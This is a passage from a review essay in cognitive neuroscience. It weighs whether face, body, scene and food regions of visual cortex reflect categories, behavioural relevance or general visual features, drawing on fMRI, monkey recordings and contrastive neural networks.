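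Ritchie and colleagues depart from this older view in two ways. First, they drop the idea of a preferred category. Peelen and Downing were explaining why category regions exist, and in their account each region still has a preferred category, which it describes in a format suited to some task. Ritchie and colleagues regard a patch as the visual part of a network for one type of behaviour, and expect it to represent anything visible that helps with that behaviour, whatever its category. Second, their account includes the current goal. Where a woman is looking is normally social information, but for someone running along a crowded path it also shows where there will be room to pass. Ritchie and colleagues expect patches that serve navigation to use this information in that situation, perhaps by representing it themselves.

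### A code that is widespread but locally sparse

Ritchie and colleagues reject category regions, so they must explain why the cortex appears to have them. To do this, they adapt an analysis by Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024). Earlier research had shown that a fairly small number of dimensions, such as how animal-like a thing is, can summarise people's judgements of how similar objects are. Each object gets a score on every dimension. Contier and colleagues used these scores to predict fMRI responses to pictures of the objects. The predictions worked across large parts of the cortex, but any one place reflected only some of the dimensions.

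Ritchie and colleagues describe their own version in words, but its core can be written as a sum:

response of a patch = Σ_d (w_d × s_d)

Here s_d is the picture's score on dimension d, and w_d is the patch's weight for that dimension. The code is widespread if most dimensions have some weight in many patches, and locally sparse if only a few have substantial weight in a given patch.

A hypothetical patch near the place area has a weight of 1 for spatial layout and 0.1 for the presence of an agent. A picture of an empty path scores 3 on layout and 0 on agents, so the patch responds at 3. A close-up of a woman glancing to one side scores 0.5 on layout and 3 on agents, so the patch responds at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A localizer would identify this patch as scene-selective. In Ritchie and colleagues' model, it is a patch of sparse coding dominated by a dimension that usually matters for navigation.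 They would also want to explain the small response to the woman rather than dismiss it as noise.

The model offers a way to reconcile two long-standing views, that the brain represents faces in a dedicated module and that it represents them in a pattern spread over the cortex. If the code is both widespread and sparse in places, there may be real evidence for each view. Ritchie and colleagues expect the balance between widespread and sparse coding to vary across dimensions. Shape and colour may have weight almost everywhere, while written words may have weight only in one small area, because reading is a late and specialised skill that depends on connections to language.

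They also need to explain why the clusters appear in roughly the same places in nearly everyone. They accept three influences that other researchers had proposed for category regions: connections to the rest of the brain, a patch's stage of visual processing, and rough maps of simpler visual properties that are in place early. Face selectivity, for example, is usually thought to develop where the cortex already favours the centre of gaze and rounded shapes.

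The best evidence for the influence of early vision is that monkeys raised without seeing faces don't develop face patches. Ritchie and colleagues observe that these monkeys also miss ordinary face-to-face interaction. They might lack face patches because they never saw faces, or because faces never became useful to them. Raising monkeys that see many faces on a screen but never interact with anyone face to face would help separate these explanations.

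Contier and colleagues' results support the form of this model better than its content. Their dimensions came from similarity judgements, and Ritchie and colleagues explicitly propose replacing those with dimensions of behavioural relevance, which would capture the way useful properties vary together in real scenes. Nobody has yet derived such dimensions and shown that they predict brain responses better than the similarity dimensions do. The similarity dimensions already recover the locations of the known category regions. A defender of categories can accept that result, since people probably judge two dogs to be similar partly because both are dogs.

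Ritchie and colleagues make two predictions:

- Parts of the cortex known for one category should respond, to varying degrees, to a wide range of visual properties. A plot of responses to many things should show a slope and not a step.
- The strength of this selectivity, and the area of cortex that shows it, should change when people take up goals that call on different kinds of natural behaviour.

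A plot of the face area's responses to 720 kinds of object supports graded selectivity, because it shows no clear step between faces and everything else. The evidence cited for the effect of goals comes from studies in which people learned to read an alphabet made of pictures of faces or scenes. Afterwards, these letters evoked stronger responses in areas on the left side of the brain already associated with reading ordinary text. The studies show that the cortex responds differently when pictures of faces acquire a new use, but the change could be a lasting effect of training rather than an effect of the current goal. A better test would show trained readers the same letters twice, once to read and once to judge the age of the faces.

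### Which behaviours count

A theory built on behaviour has to explain why only some of the many things people do shape the cortex. Wen and Bi, who fully endorse the move away from categories, make this their main question. Research in their own field gives them some reason to endorse that move. In 2021, Bi and colleagues reported that the layout of visual features in this part of the cortex reflects how relevant those features are to fight or flight, navigation and handling objects, rather than the objects' categories. Wen and Bi assume that the brain favours behaviours essential for survival and adaptation, and they give tool use as an example that is relatively distinctive of humans.

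Wen and Bi think language deserves particular attention. In one type of experiment, nine-month-old infants see several members of a category, such as various animals. Some hear a made-up noun with each one ("look at the toma"), some hear a phrase without a new noun, and some hear tones. They then see a new animal next to something from another category, such as a fruit. Only the infants who heard the noun show signs of having formed the category. Wen and Bi add that networks trained on language and images together match human visual cortex better than networks trained on images alone. They also cite a study of patients with damage that disrupted the connection between visual cortex and part of the language system. This disruption changed how the patients' visual cortex represented objects.

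Wen and Bi's account supports this case but also complicates it. If they are right, one of the most important human behaviours consists largely of putting things into categories and naming them. A parent who calls out "dog!" to a child on the path is categorising as part of ordinary life, which is hard to square with the claim that categorising isn't a natural behaviour. For humans, an object's category may be one of its most behaviourally relevant properties. Wen and Bi don't draw this conclusion, and they say it is still unclear how visual cortex adjusts its codes to serve language.

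Other researchers treat object recognition as the main function of ventral temporal cortex. Hiersche and Saygin (2025) start from this position in *Leveraging ventral temporal cortex's primary role in object recognition*. In the standard version of the view, as Peelen and Downing describe it, this cortex works out an object's shape for comparison with memory, and other parts of the brain assess whether the object matters to the current goal. The jogger's visual cortex would then represent the dog in much the same way in either case, and the decision to pet or avoid it would depend on that later assessment. The recognition view is therefore compatible with evidence that goals change behaviour, but it would be much harder to reconcile with evidence that goals change which images a visual region prefers.

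In a reply to the commentaries, Ritchie and co-authors acknowledge that some raised important issues about whether and how the new framework contrasts with category selectivity. They accept that much theoretical and empirical work remains.

### Where the views make different predictions

Selectivity for categories is hard to distinguish from selectivity for what matters to behaviour, because lasting relevance could produce category regions. Suppose that evolution and childhood gave the cortex a patch that responds to whatever matters most in dealing with other people, which is nearly always a face or a body. The patch would respond to cartoon faces and cat faces, and a search through millions of images would still return faces. The label "face area" would correctly describe its responses to nearly every picture. The patch could also break down on its own, as something seems to have done in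 the two people who see distortions in faces but not in objects.

Ritchie and colleagues come close to describing such a patch themselves. They say that faces and bodies may matter for some forms of behaviour whatever the current goal, and that regions are clusters of coding for dimensions that are usually relevant. If that were the whole proposal, it would mainly explain why category regions exist, and Kanwisher could accept most of it.

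The place area illustrates how predictions could differ. The table compares the category reading, lasting relevance alone, and Ritchie and colleagues' proposal, which combines lasting relevance with the current goal.

| What the person sees and does | Category | Lasting relevance only | Lasting relevance and current goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty street, in an ordinary localizer | Strong response | Strong response | Strong response |
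| A road arrow on a blank background, in an ordinary localizer | Weak, because it isn't a scene | Fairly strong, because arrows are useful for finding the way | Fairly strong, and stronger still when planning a route |
| A woman glancing to one side, while planning a way past her | Weak, apart from any general effect of attention | Weak, because gaze seldom matters for navigation | Stronger than when judging the woman's mood |

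The arrow would help to separate lasting relevance from category, but such tests rarely rule out other explanations. If the place area responded strongly, someone defending the category account could say that the arrow made people imagine a street, and someone defending the feature account could attribute the response to the arrow's straight edges. The picture of the woman avoids both problems because the image is the same in the two tasks and only the goal differs.

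Even then, not every change would count against the category reading. Goal modulation, a change in the response to the same image when only the current goal changes, can take at least two forms. A gain change scales all of a patch's responses and keeps their order. If attending to the route multiplied every response in the invented patch by 1.5, the response to the empty path would rise from 3 to 4.5 and the response to the woman from 0.8 to 1.2. Retuning changes which images the patch responds to most strongly. If planning a way past people raised the weight for agents from 0.1 to 1, the response to the path would stay at 3 but the response to the woman would rise to 3.5, making it the stronger of the two.

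Ritchie and colleagues' model seems to involve retuning, since they expect a change of goal to shift how the dimensions are distributed over the cortex. But a gain change alone could satisfy their stated prediction. In the example, the gain change raises the difference between path and woman from 2.2 to 3.3, so selectivity looks stronger when researchers measure it as a difference. More voxels would probably pass the significance threshold, so the selective area would also look larger. The category reading already allows for such effects of attention.

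Another difficulty is that the model can accommodate a negative result. When a property matters to a behaviour only occasionally, as gaze does to navigation, Ritchie and colleagues allow two possibilities. The goal may strengthen a weak response already present in the navigation patch, or the patch may receive the information from one specialised for social cues. They say that experiments will have to decide which is right in each case. But the second possibility is close to what a defender of categories would say about the jogger, which is that one region processes the woman, another processes the path, and the two exchange information. If the place area turned out not to respond to the woman's gaze under any goal, Ritchie and colleagues could still say that the social patches had supplied the information. For such a result to count against the model, they would need to say in advance which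 patches should retune, and for which goals.

Large studies now show people thousands of pictures during a single task. Ritchie and colleagues propose also giving people many tasks, potentially dozens, built around natural behaviour. They suggest comparing people with different experience too, such as chess players or birdwatchers. Such studies are a good way to examine lasting relevance, because years of practice have changed what a chessboard or a warbler means to experts.

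Artificial networks have so far done little to show whether selectivity reflects category or relevance to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues object that studies which train networks to categorise faces and objects, including the one by Dobs and colleagues, confirm the category view without testing it. But relevance doesn't obviously explain the face units in ResNet-50 any better than category does, since faces were at most indirectly useful to that network. Ritchie and colleagues expect networks trained only to classify objects or scenes to predict brain responses poorly across a wide range of pictures and tasks, and think researchers will have to build new networks.

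## The case that units track general visual features

On the feature reading, visual cortex represents every image using the same large set of visual properties, and a face-selective region is one that happens to respond most strongly to faces. The region doesn't have to classify images as faces, and faces don't have to be useful to the viewer. Clocks and apples share some visual properties with faces, so they should also evoke some response in the region.

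Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) developed this view most fully in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained networks without labels or a task involving faces, then looked for face-selective units.

### Learning to tell pictures apart

Contrastive learning trains a network without telling it what any picture shows. It usually goes like this:

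1. Take a picture and make two altered copies, for instance by cropping it in two different places and shifting the colours of one copy.
2. Run both copies through the network, which turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. Do the same with a batch of other pictures.
4. Adjust the network's connections so that the two copies of one picture get more similar embeddings, and copies of different pictures get less similar ones.
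5. Repeat with new batches.

The training reduces a quantity called the loss. In a common version, the loss for copy i, whose partner is copy j, is:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z is an embedding, and sim measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). The sum runs over every other copy in the batch, including the partner. The constant τ sets how much the most similar wrong pictures count.

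Suppose τ is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and two copies of other pictures each have a similarity of 0.1. The loss is about 0.34. If the partner's similarity were also 0.1, the loss would be about 1.10. It would also be about 1.10 if the network gave every picture the same embedding, so the network can't reach a low loss by ignoring the differences between pictures.

The formula doesn't include categories. They emerge because pictures that look alike tend to show the same kind of thing, and the network gives such pictures similar embeddings. For example, the embeddings of two portraits end up closer to each other than either is to the embedding of a bus picture.

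Prince and colleagues' main network used a related method, Barlow Twins, which compares the numbers in the embeddings instead of comparing pictures:

loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Cᵢⱼ²

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch, between the i-th number for the first copies and the j-th number for the second copies. The first term is small when each number is the same for both copies of a picture. The second term, weighted by the constant λ, is small when different numbers carry different information. A number that never varied couldn't correlate with anything, so here too the network has to distinguish between pictures. Prince and colleagues argue that the method is contrastive in effect. They also trained a second network that explicitly pulled five copies of each picture towards their average and pushed them away from recently seen pictures.

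### Selective units without labels

The main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. To find selective units, Prince and colleagues showed it a standard human localizer, with 288 greyscale pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, plus scrambled pictures. Their selectivity criterion was much the same as Lu and Wang's, but their image set included ordinary objects (cars and guitars).

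Every layer contained units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and later layers generally had more of them, with stronger preferences. In one late layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these categories. The preferences persisted on a second set of 400 colour pictures with more varied objects. Prince and colleagues also found units selective for each category in the second contrastive network, though fewer for bodies, and in an AlexNet trained with labels to classify ImageNet images.

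*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* had earlier reported face-selective units in an AlexNet with random connections, which would mean that selectivity doesn't require experience. When Prince and colleagues checked this in the same late layer of an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of units passed the test, but their preferences were about half as strong and didn't carry over to the second set of pictures. An untrained network can therefore pass a localizer by responding to incidental features of its pictures, which is another reason to retest selective units on new images.

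### What the units contribute

Prince and colleagues then silenced each group of units by setting its activations to zero. The network had not been trained to classify images, so they first trained a simple readout to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes using the network's late activations. A penalty kept most of the readout's connections close to zero, so each class depended on few units. Before silencing, the readout's top five predictions included the correct class 61.5% of the time on average.

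Silencing the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds and of classes whose photographs include people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected classes fell by 53.2 percentage points, which Prince and colleagues measured on photographs they hadn't used to pick those classes. Silencing the scene units barely changed accuracy on those ten classes (it rose by 2.4 points) and mainly impaired recognition of some places and large objects. Silencing the body units impaired recognition of animals and clothing. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from silencing one kind of unit was almost unrelated to the damage from silencing another, with an average correlation of 0.02.

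So units can have separate functions in a network that nobody divided into modules. This weakens an argument for the category reading, because selective impairments like those seen in some patients don't require machinery built for one category.

Prince and colleagues also found that the more strongly a class normally activated a group of units, the more silencing that group impaired recognition of the class (average correlation −0.57). Silencing the same number of random units produced no such pattern. If the face units only detected faces, silencing them would have impaired recognition of some classes and had no effect on the rest.

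However, the dogs and seat belts are weak evidence for general features. Dogs have faces, and Kanwisher already counts cat faces among the things the human face area responds to. The seat belt photographs contain human faces. ImageNet also has no class for faces, so the experiment never tested whether the network could still recognise them.

The word units provide stronger evidence. Silencing them most impaired recognition of insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Insects, unlike dust jackets, have no writing on them. Prince and colleagues suggest that insects and letters may share thin lines, and that early experience with thin-lined objects could prepare people for reading. They cite a brain study in which a word-selective area responded more to insects than to chairs or cars. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that ImageNet contains little text. In that case, the "word"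 units may be thin-line detectors that happened to pass the test for word selectivity, which is how the feature account explains category selectivity in general.

### Why the weights had to be positive

To compare the units with the brain, Prince and colleagues used fMRI recordings from eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. They predicted each face-selective voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activations of the network's face units, and did the same for bodies, scenes and words. They fitted the weights to each person's responses to 1,000 photographs, used another 1,000 to choose the layer, and tested the predictions on 515 new photographs.

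They allowed only positive weights, and as few as possible. If negative weights are allowed, a unit can predict a voxel that has the opposite preferences. For example, a scene unit might respond at 3 to scenes, 1 to objects and 0 to faces, while a voxel in the face area responds at 0 to scenes, 2 to objects and 3 to faces. An ordinary regression can give the unit a weight of −1, add 3, and predict the voxel perfectly, which would make the scene unit look like an excellent model of the face area. With only positive weights, the best available weight is zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the prediction.

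This happened with the real data when Prince and colleagues removed the constraints. Every group of selective units then predicted every kind of region reasonably well, whereas with the constraints the best predictor was nearly always the group with the matching preference. In *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems*, Prince, Conwell and colleagues (2024) also criticize the usual method because it can alter a network's features so much that a good prediction may be due more to the fitting than to the network. The network's design gives another reason for the constraints. An AlexNet unit passes on only positive activation, so a unit that outputs zero for faces doesn't send later layers the same signal as one that responds to them.

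The table gives the average correlations between prediction and measurement in four of the 11 regions. The last column shows how well the network predicted which pairs of pictures evoke similar patterns of activity across a region.

| Region | Average response | Similarity of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Parahippocampal place area | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Extrastriate body area | 0.48 | 0.45 |
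| Visual word form area | 0.28 | 0.41 |

A network trained only to recognise 3,372 people predicted the face area less well, at 0.32 for the average response and 0.16 for the patterns. This suggests that the face area's responses to everyday scenes depend on features useful for much more than telling people apart. But the face network was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on scenes such as kitchens or streets. In a mixed set of photographs, a model can also do well largely by detecting whether a face is visible.

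Prince and colleagues leave open the separate question of whether general features explain how the face area distinguishes one face from another. They note that networks trained only on objects are poor at telling individuals apart, which suggests that the brain needs some face-specific training. But they also cite recordings from inside the brains of 33 patients, in which features learned from ImageNet matched the responses to sets of faces better than features learned from faces did.

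### A map of object space

The inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, roughly the counterpart of the human regions, also has patches for faces, bodies and scenes. Between these patches lie large areas that had no known preference. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) asked whether one scheme could account for both the patches and the areas between them.

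They first electrically stimulated a spot in one of the unexplained areas of macaque cortex and looked for other places that became active. This revealed a network of three connected patches. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, the network's cells responded to things as different as spiders, helicopters and chairs, which all have thin parts that stick out.

Bao and colleagues then ran their pictures through an AlexNet trained to classify objects. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations in a late layer varied most. The first direction ran roughly from stubby to spiky, and the second from inanimate to animate. Together they divide objects into four groups. Faces are stubby and animate, bodies are spiky and animate, and the helicopters and chairs are spiky and inanimate. The fourth group contains stubby, inanimate things such as radios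 and cups. It had no known counterpart in the brain, but Bao and colleagues found one when they scanned monkeys looking at such objects.

This evidence is impressive because the feature space predicted a set of patches that nobody had been looking for. A theory of specialized mechanisms for faces, bodies and scenes gives no reason to expect a patch for radios and cups.

To study single cells, Bao and colleagues showed monkeys 51 objects, each from 24 angles, and recorded from 482 neurons. They modelled a cell's response as a weighted sum of an image's positions on 50 dimensions of the space. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in which its response grows. Ritchie and colleagues' model is based on a sum of the same form, but its dimensions come from behaviour instead of a network's activations. In a check on 29 cells, Bao and colleagues' model explained 49.1% of the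 variance in the responses. Half of the trials predicted 87.8% of the variance in the other half, so the model captured a little over half of the variance that could be explained.

Two further experiments compared the space with category labels as explanations. In one, Bao and colleagues chose pictures of bodies that lay only slightly in the body direction, and pictures of other things that lay equally far along it. They concluded that position in the space described the body patch's responses better than the label "body" did. In the other, they scanned monkeys looking at made-up objects designed to fall in each of the four quarters of the space. The scans showed the same arrangement of patches, even though the objects in the face quarter did not look like faces.

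The labels for the dimensions are less certain than the map itself. When Bao and colleagues computed the space from a different set of 1,593 images, the second dimension separated curved shapes from straight-edged ones and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. The animals in the original set may have been curvier than the other objects. A map with two dimensions is also coarse. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* located the four networks in two more monkeys but found gaps between them that the four couldn't account for, and proposed a map with 25 dimensions.

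It is also unclear how well the scheme applies to the human brain. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* mapped an AlexNet's feature space smoothly onto a flat sheet, and clusters for faces and scenes formed on it. But the animate-to-inanimate and large-to-small directions on the sheet were at right angles to each other, whereas in the human brain both run from the inner side of the cortex to the outer.

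### Whether features are categories under another name

A defender of categories can object that this account merely renames categories as features. If the relevant "feature" is whatever direction in a network's activations leads towards faces, saying that a cell responds to it is hardly different from saying that the cell responds to faces. The names researchers give the dimensions don't weaken this objection, since "animate" is itself a category.

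The best reply is that a visual feature can predict differences in a unit's response to objects that aren't faces, because it has a different value for a clock, a cup and a chair. The label "face" is zero for all three, so it can't predict those differences.

Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested such predictions in macaque face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to other things. According to Prince and colleagues, the study used 447 faces and 932 other objects. Vinken and colleagues could predict how strongly a cell preferred faces from its responses to the other objects alone. Suppose two cells both respond weakly to objects, but one responds more to an apple than to a chair, and the other responds to them equally. If faces differ from chairs in the same way that apples do, but more so, the first cell should prefer faces more strongly. Networks trained on ImageNet also predicted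 the cells' responses better than networks trained only on faces. Earlier work with networks had suggested that a whole region's responses to images outside its preferred category are continuous with its responses to images within it, and this study extends that idea to single neurons.

Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman (2022) and their co-authors tested whether face neurons respond to a graded category, so that an apple evokes a response because it looks slightly like a face. They used an algorithm that repeatedly changed synthetic images to raise the response of a monkey's face neuron. The resulting images drove the neurons strongly, but people rated them low in "faceness". Illusory faces, such as the one people see in the front of a car, allow the opposite test. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared responses to 100 pictures of such objects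 and 100 matched objects that don't create the illusion. Some cells responded more to the illusory faces, but the responses depended more on the objects' parts than on the arrangement that makes people see a face.

These results show that face cells respond to something other than how much people think an image looks like a face, but they don't rule out a role for category. *Mapping object space dimensions* reviews studies in monkeys and people in which shape and category each explained some of the response that the other didn't.

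The most serious challenge to a purely general code comes from Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026). In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, they showed macaques up to 2,000 faces and 1,392 other objects in their main experiments, and worked out each face cell's preferred axis twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to objects. If the cells use one general code, the two axes should match.

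Averaged over the whole response, the axes from faces and the axes from objects were not aligned. Nearly all the axes from objects pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, but the axes from faces pointed in many directions. Shi and colleagues explained the mismatch by dividing the response into windows of 20 milliseconds. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes were aligned. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the code for faces changed, while the code for objects stayed the same throughout. In one face patch, 62% of the cells reversed their preferences along the first two dimensions. Cells also developed preferences for details that distinguish one person from another, such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin.

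A strong response wasn't enough to cause the switch. Animal bodies with no visible face didn't trigger it, even though they sometimes evoked stronger responses than some faces did. Some degraded faces triggered it despite evoking weak responses.

The feature reading therefore seems right about how face cells first respond, but the category reading is more accurate about what they do next. Vinken and colleagues hadn't analysed how the cells' tuning changed over time, and fMRI is too slow to separate the two stages, so the older evidence for a general code probably mixes them. An AlexNet can't make the switch because each of its units has a single fixed axis. General features may still trigger the switch, though. Shi and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent switches in many neurons outside the face patches, in response to those neurons' preferred images. Switching may be a common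 way of moving from detecting a kind of thing to examining it closely, with faces as the clearest case.

### Selectivity without a goal

Prince and colleagues' network developed units selective for faces and scenes, although it had no social or navigational tasks to perform. Relevance to behaviour is therefore not necessary for selectivity, at least in a network. This removes one reason for believing the relevance view, which is that selective regions would be hard to explain without it.

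But the relevance view is also meant to explain why the cortex has regions for only a few categories, and the network doesn't help much with this. Prince and colleagues infer that faces, bodies, scenes and words look especially distinctive among natural images, but they searched only for units selective for the classes in the localizer. A search for units selective for dogs or cars might have succeeded too, even though human visual cortex has no comparable region for cars.

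Human interests also entered the network through its training pictures. People photograph things they care about and usually put them in the middle of the frame. Other people then chose which photographs went into ImageNet, where more than a hundred of the thousand classes are dog breeds. A network that learns to tell such pictures apart will develop features suited to what people find worth photographing. The training data therefore still reflected what has lasting relevance to people, even though the experiment removed behavioural goals from the training.

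Prince and colleagues themselves stress that a network's selectivity depends on its visual "diet". Their network had very few body units, whereas the human brain devotes a lot of cortex to bodies, and they suggest that ImageNet may contain too little variety in posture and social interaction. Someone who favours the relevance view could argue that people see so many bodies in so many postures because they spend their lives dealing with other people.

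Training networks on different images would help separate how common a category is from how much it matters to people. Prince and colleagues mention two candidates, video from cameras worn by infants and photographs with every face blurred. The infant video is closer to real experience, but it still depends on where the child turns and who leans over the cot. A camera that nobody aims, such as one fixed to a lamp post, would better record what there is to see. If a network trained on its pictures still developed strong face units, human interest in faces would be a less likely explanation for them.

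## What wider sampling of images shows

Most of the evidence for category regions comes from comparing faces, bodies or scenes with a few other classes of image. Ritchie and colleagues object that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling". The objection also applies to work outside the scanner, because researchers who disturb a region with magnetic pulses, test patients or look for selective units in networks mostly use the same few classes. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, a study of single neurons in people, lists the small number of categories tested among the reasons the evidence on human neurons is still inconclusive.

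A few studies already sample images more widely. One used a model of the face area to search millions of pictures, and another showed 1,020 photographs of objects to people who see faces as distorted. A more direct check is to record the brain's responses to hundreds of kinds of things and look at them all together.

### From 18 concepts to 720

Ritchie and colleagues did this with fMRI recordings from three people who had looked at photographs from THINGS, a large collection sorted by concept, such as dog or hammer. They took a face-selective region of the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain and plotted its responses in two ways.

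First they averaged the responses to nine face concepts and to nine object concepts. The region responded much more strongly to the faces, as it would in any localizer. Then they plotted all 720 concepts separately, ranked by response. The responses formed a skewed distribution with one peak and no visible step between the faces and everything else. The ten concepts with the strongest responses included some faces, but also animals and body parts, so at least one of the nine face concepts must have evoked a weaker response than an animal or a body part.

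An artificial example shows how a large contrast can arise without a boundary. Suppose the 720 responses are random draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The k-th largest value is then, on average:

1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/720

The largest value averages about 7.16, the ninth largest 4.44 and the tenth largest 4.33, so no gap separates the top nine from the rest. But the top nine together average about 5.3, while nine values picked at random average 1. Someone who saw only these two groups would find a fivefold difference and a selectivity index of 0.68, even though all the values came from one distribution.

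### What a missing step can show

So a strong contrast doesn't require a boundary. But the nine values in the example were chosen after the fact because they were the largest, whereas researchers choose face concepts because they are faces. Nine values picked at random from the 720 would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of averaging 5.3 or more. If concepts chosen in advance by their label turn out to have unusually strong responses, the label helps predict the region's responses, whether or not a gap separates them from the weaker ones.

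Nine faces among 720 concepts are also too few to form a visible second peak. Suppose faces really are a separate population, with a mean response of 2.5, while the other 711 concepts have a mean of 1. If both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, they are very clearly separated, with a d′ of 3. A plot of all 720 would still show about 98 responses between 1.5 and 2, 18 between 2 and 2.5, 4 between 2.5 and 3, and 1 above that. The counts fall smoothly, so the faces look like the tail of a single distribution.

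The shape of the plot depends on the picture collection as well as on the cortex. Adding 300 portraits and removing the animals would probably produce a second peak, while adding dolls, masks, statues and monkeys instead would fill the space between faces and hammers, even though nothing in the brain had changed. Some photographs also fit more than one category, since a picture of a hat may show the wearer's face. A more informative experiment would change a picture from a face into something else in small, equal steps and look for a sudden drop in the response.

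The category view can explain the animals near the top of the list, because animals have faces too. Body parts are harder to explain, though a defender of categories could reply that a body-selective region lies close by, so a voxel may mix signals from both regions. Ritchie and colleagues see the list as evidence that the face-selective region responds to whatever matters for dealing with people and other agents. Someone who favours general features could say that animals and body parts share curves and textures with faces.

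The reanalysis is therefore good evidence against a region that responds in an all-or-none way to faces. Kanwisher hadn't proposed one, though, and treats specialisation as a matter of degree. Behavioural relevance and general features both predict a smooth slope, so finding one doesn't favour either account. Ritchie and colleagues add that the three participants did only one task, and that the distribution might have had a different shape during another.

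In a conference abstract from May 2026, van Dyck and Dobs reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, also from the brain responses of three people who viewed images from hundreds of THINGS categories. They identified response features shared by all three brains and scored each category by how strongly it engaged selective features. Faces, bodies and scenes still stood out. So did some other categories not previously known to evoke selective responses, but the abstract doesn't name them.

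The two findings are compatible because a category can rank near the top even when responses decline smoothly, with no gap below it. Van Dyck and Dobs' result is evidence against the idea that the preferences for faces, bodies and scenes exist only because researchers compared them with too few things. But the additional selectivities support Ritchie and colleagues' complaint that the usual list of categories reflects what people chose to test.

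An earlier study by Van Dyck, Dobs and Martin Hebart, *Multidimensional feature tuning in category-selective areas of human visual cortex*, offers one way to combine the two descriptions. They broke down the responses inside face, body and scene areas into simpler components and found overlapping patterns of activity. So a region can respond most strongly to faces overall while parts of it respond to several different properties.

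*Encoding models uncover fine-grained feature selectivity for bodies, hands and tools* describes a similar mixture in other areas. The researchers scanned three people in six sessions each and fitted network-based models to their responses to individual pictures. When they ran the models on millions of new pictures, the body, hand and tool areas kept clear category preferences. But areas with the same preferred category were sensitive to different features, so the label "body-selective" can be accurate for two areas without describing how they differ.

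Even when a method learns its features from brain recordings, researchers can reintroduce the old categories when they summarise the results. In *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), a model learned a set of visual prototypes and predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of them. For the occipital face area, the extrastriate body area and the place area, the four prototypes with the highest weights matched the expected category. This supports the familiar names as descriptions of what excites each region most. But the team averaged the weights over regions that others had already defined, and the top four prototypes leave out the rest of each region's response profile, much as labelling a unit by the images that activate it most leaves out its other responses.

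### Food and tools

The most interesting new category found through wide sampling is food. In 2022 and 2023, three teams separately analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset, which holds fMRI responses to thousands of everyday photographs. They looked for patterns that accounted for variation in the responses, without first dividing the pictures into the usual categories. They recovered familiar preferences, such as the one for faces, and also found cortex that responded differently when a picture contained food. In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, one of the teams, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), identified two food-selective regions on the underside of the brain, consistently across eight people.

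Food is a promising case for the category interpretation because foods look so different from one another. A banana, a bowl of rice and a slice of pizza have little in common except that people eat them, so it isn't obvious which simple visual feature would group them together. Jain and colleagues suggest that this variety may have made the preference for food harder to find.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest instead that this cortex might respond to what people can do with an object by hand, with food as one example. The food responses show no clear step between food and other things, and they lie on both sides of face-selective cortex, in areas where other researchers have found preferences for tools. People pick up and move both food and tools with practised, stereotyped actions.

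Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, tested this idea. They made a set of 48 greyscale pictures, with eight in each of six groups:

- foods that people usually eat with their hands alone
- tools for preparing food
- tools that people use on themselves, near the face or head
- tools that people use on other objects
- objects that people can handle but that aren't tools
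- animals

Each group included both longer and more compact shapes, so a preference for elongated objects couldn't by itself explain a preference for tools. Separate groups of online participants judged which pictures were alike and rated how people use the objects, including how much force they use and how close to the body they use them. They judged the foods and tools to have similar action-related properties. Another 20 people then viewed the pictures in a scanner, and the graspable foods evoked responses similar to those for tools in location, strength and pattern.

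This is better evidence for behavioural relevance than the skewed plot of 720 concepts, because the researchers predicted beforehand which two categories would resemble each other and why. A sandwich and a hammer belong to different categories and look different, but people handle them in comparable ways. The design also avoids a problem in several earlier studies, which defined food selectivity as a stronger response to food than to tools. That definition would exclude any area that responds strongly to both.

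There are two reasons for caution. In the main experiment, participants judged whether each object was longer or shorter than their own hand, which may have made them think about holding the objects and so made the brain's responses to foods and tools more alike. The ordinary objects in the accompanying localizer were vehicles and furniture, so comparing foods or tools with them would also pick out any brain region that responds to small, graspable things. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a task unrelated to hands and to include foods that people can't grasp, such as soup.

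The three large studies reported no preference for tools, which might also have made the preference for food look more distinctive than it was. The preprint of *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* points out that their photographs did include scissors and kitchen utensils. One team suggested that it had missed this preference because it looked only at the underside of the brain, whereas the preference for tools is often clearest on the outer side.

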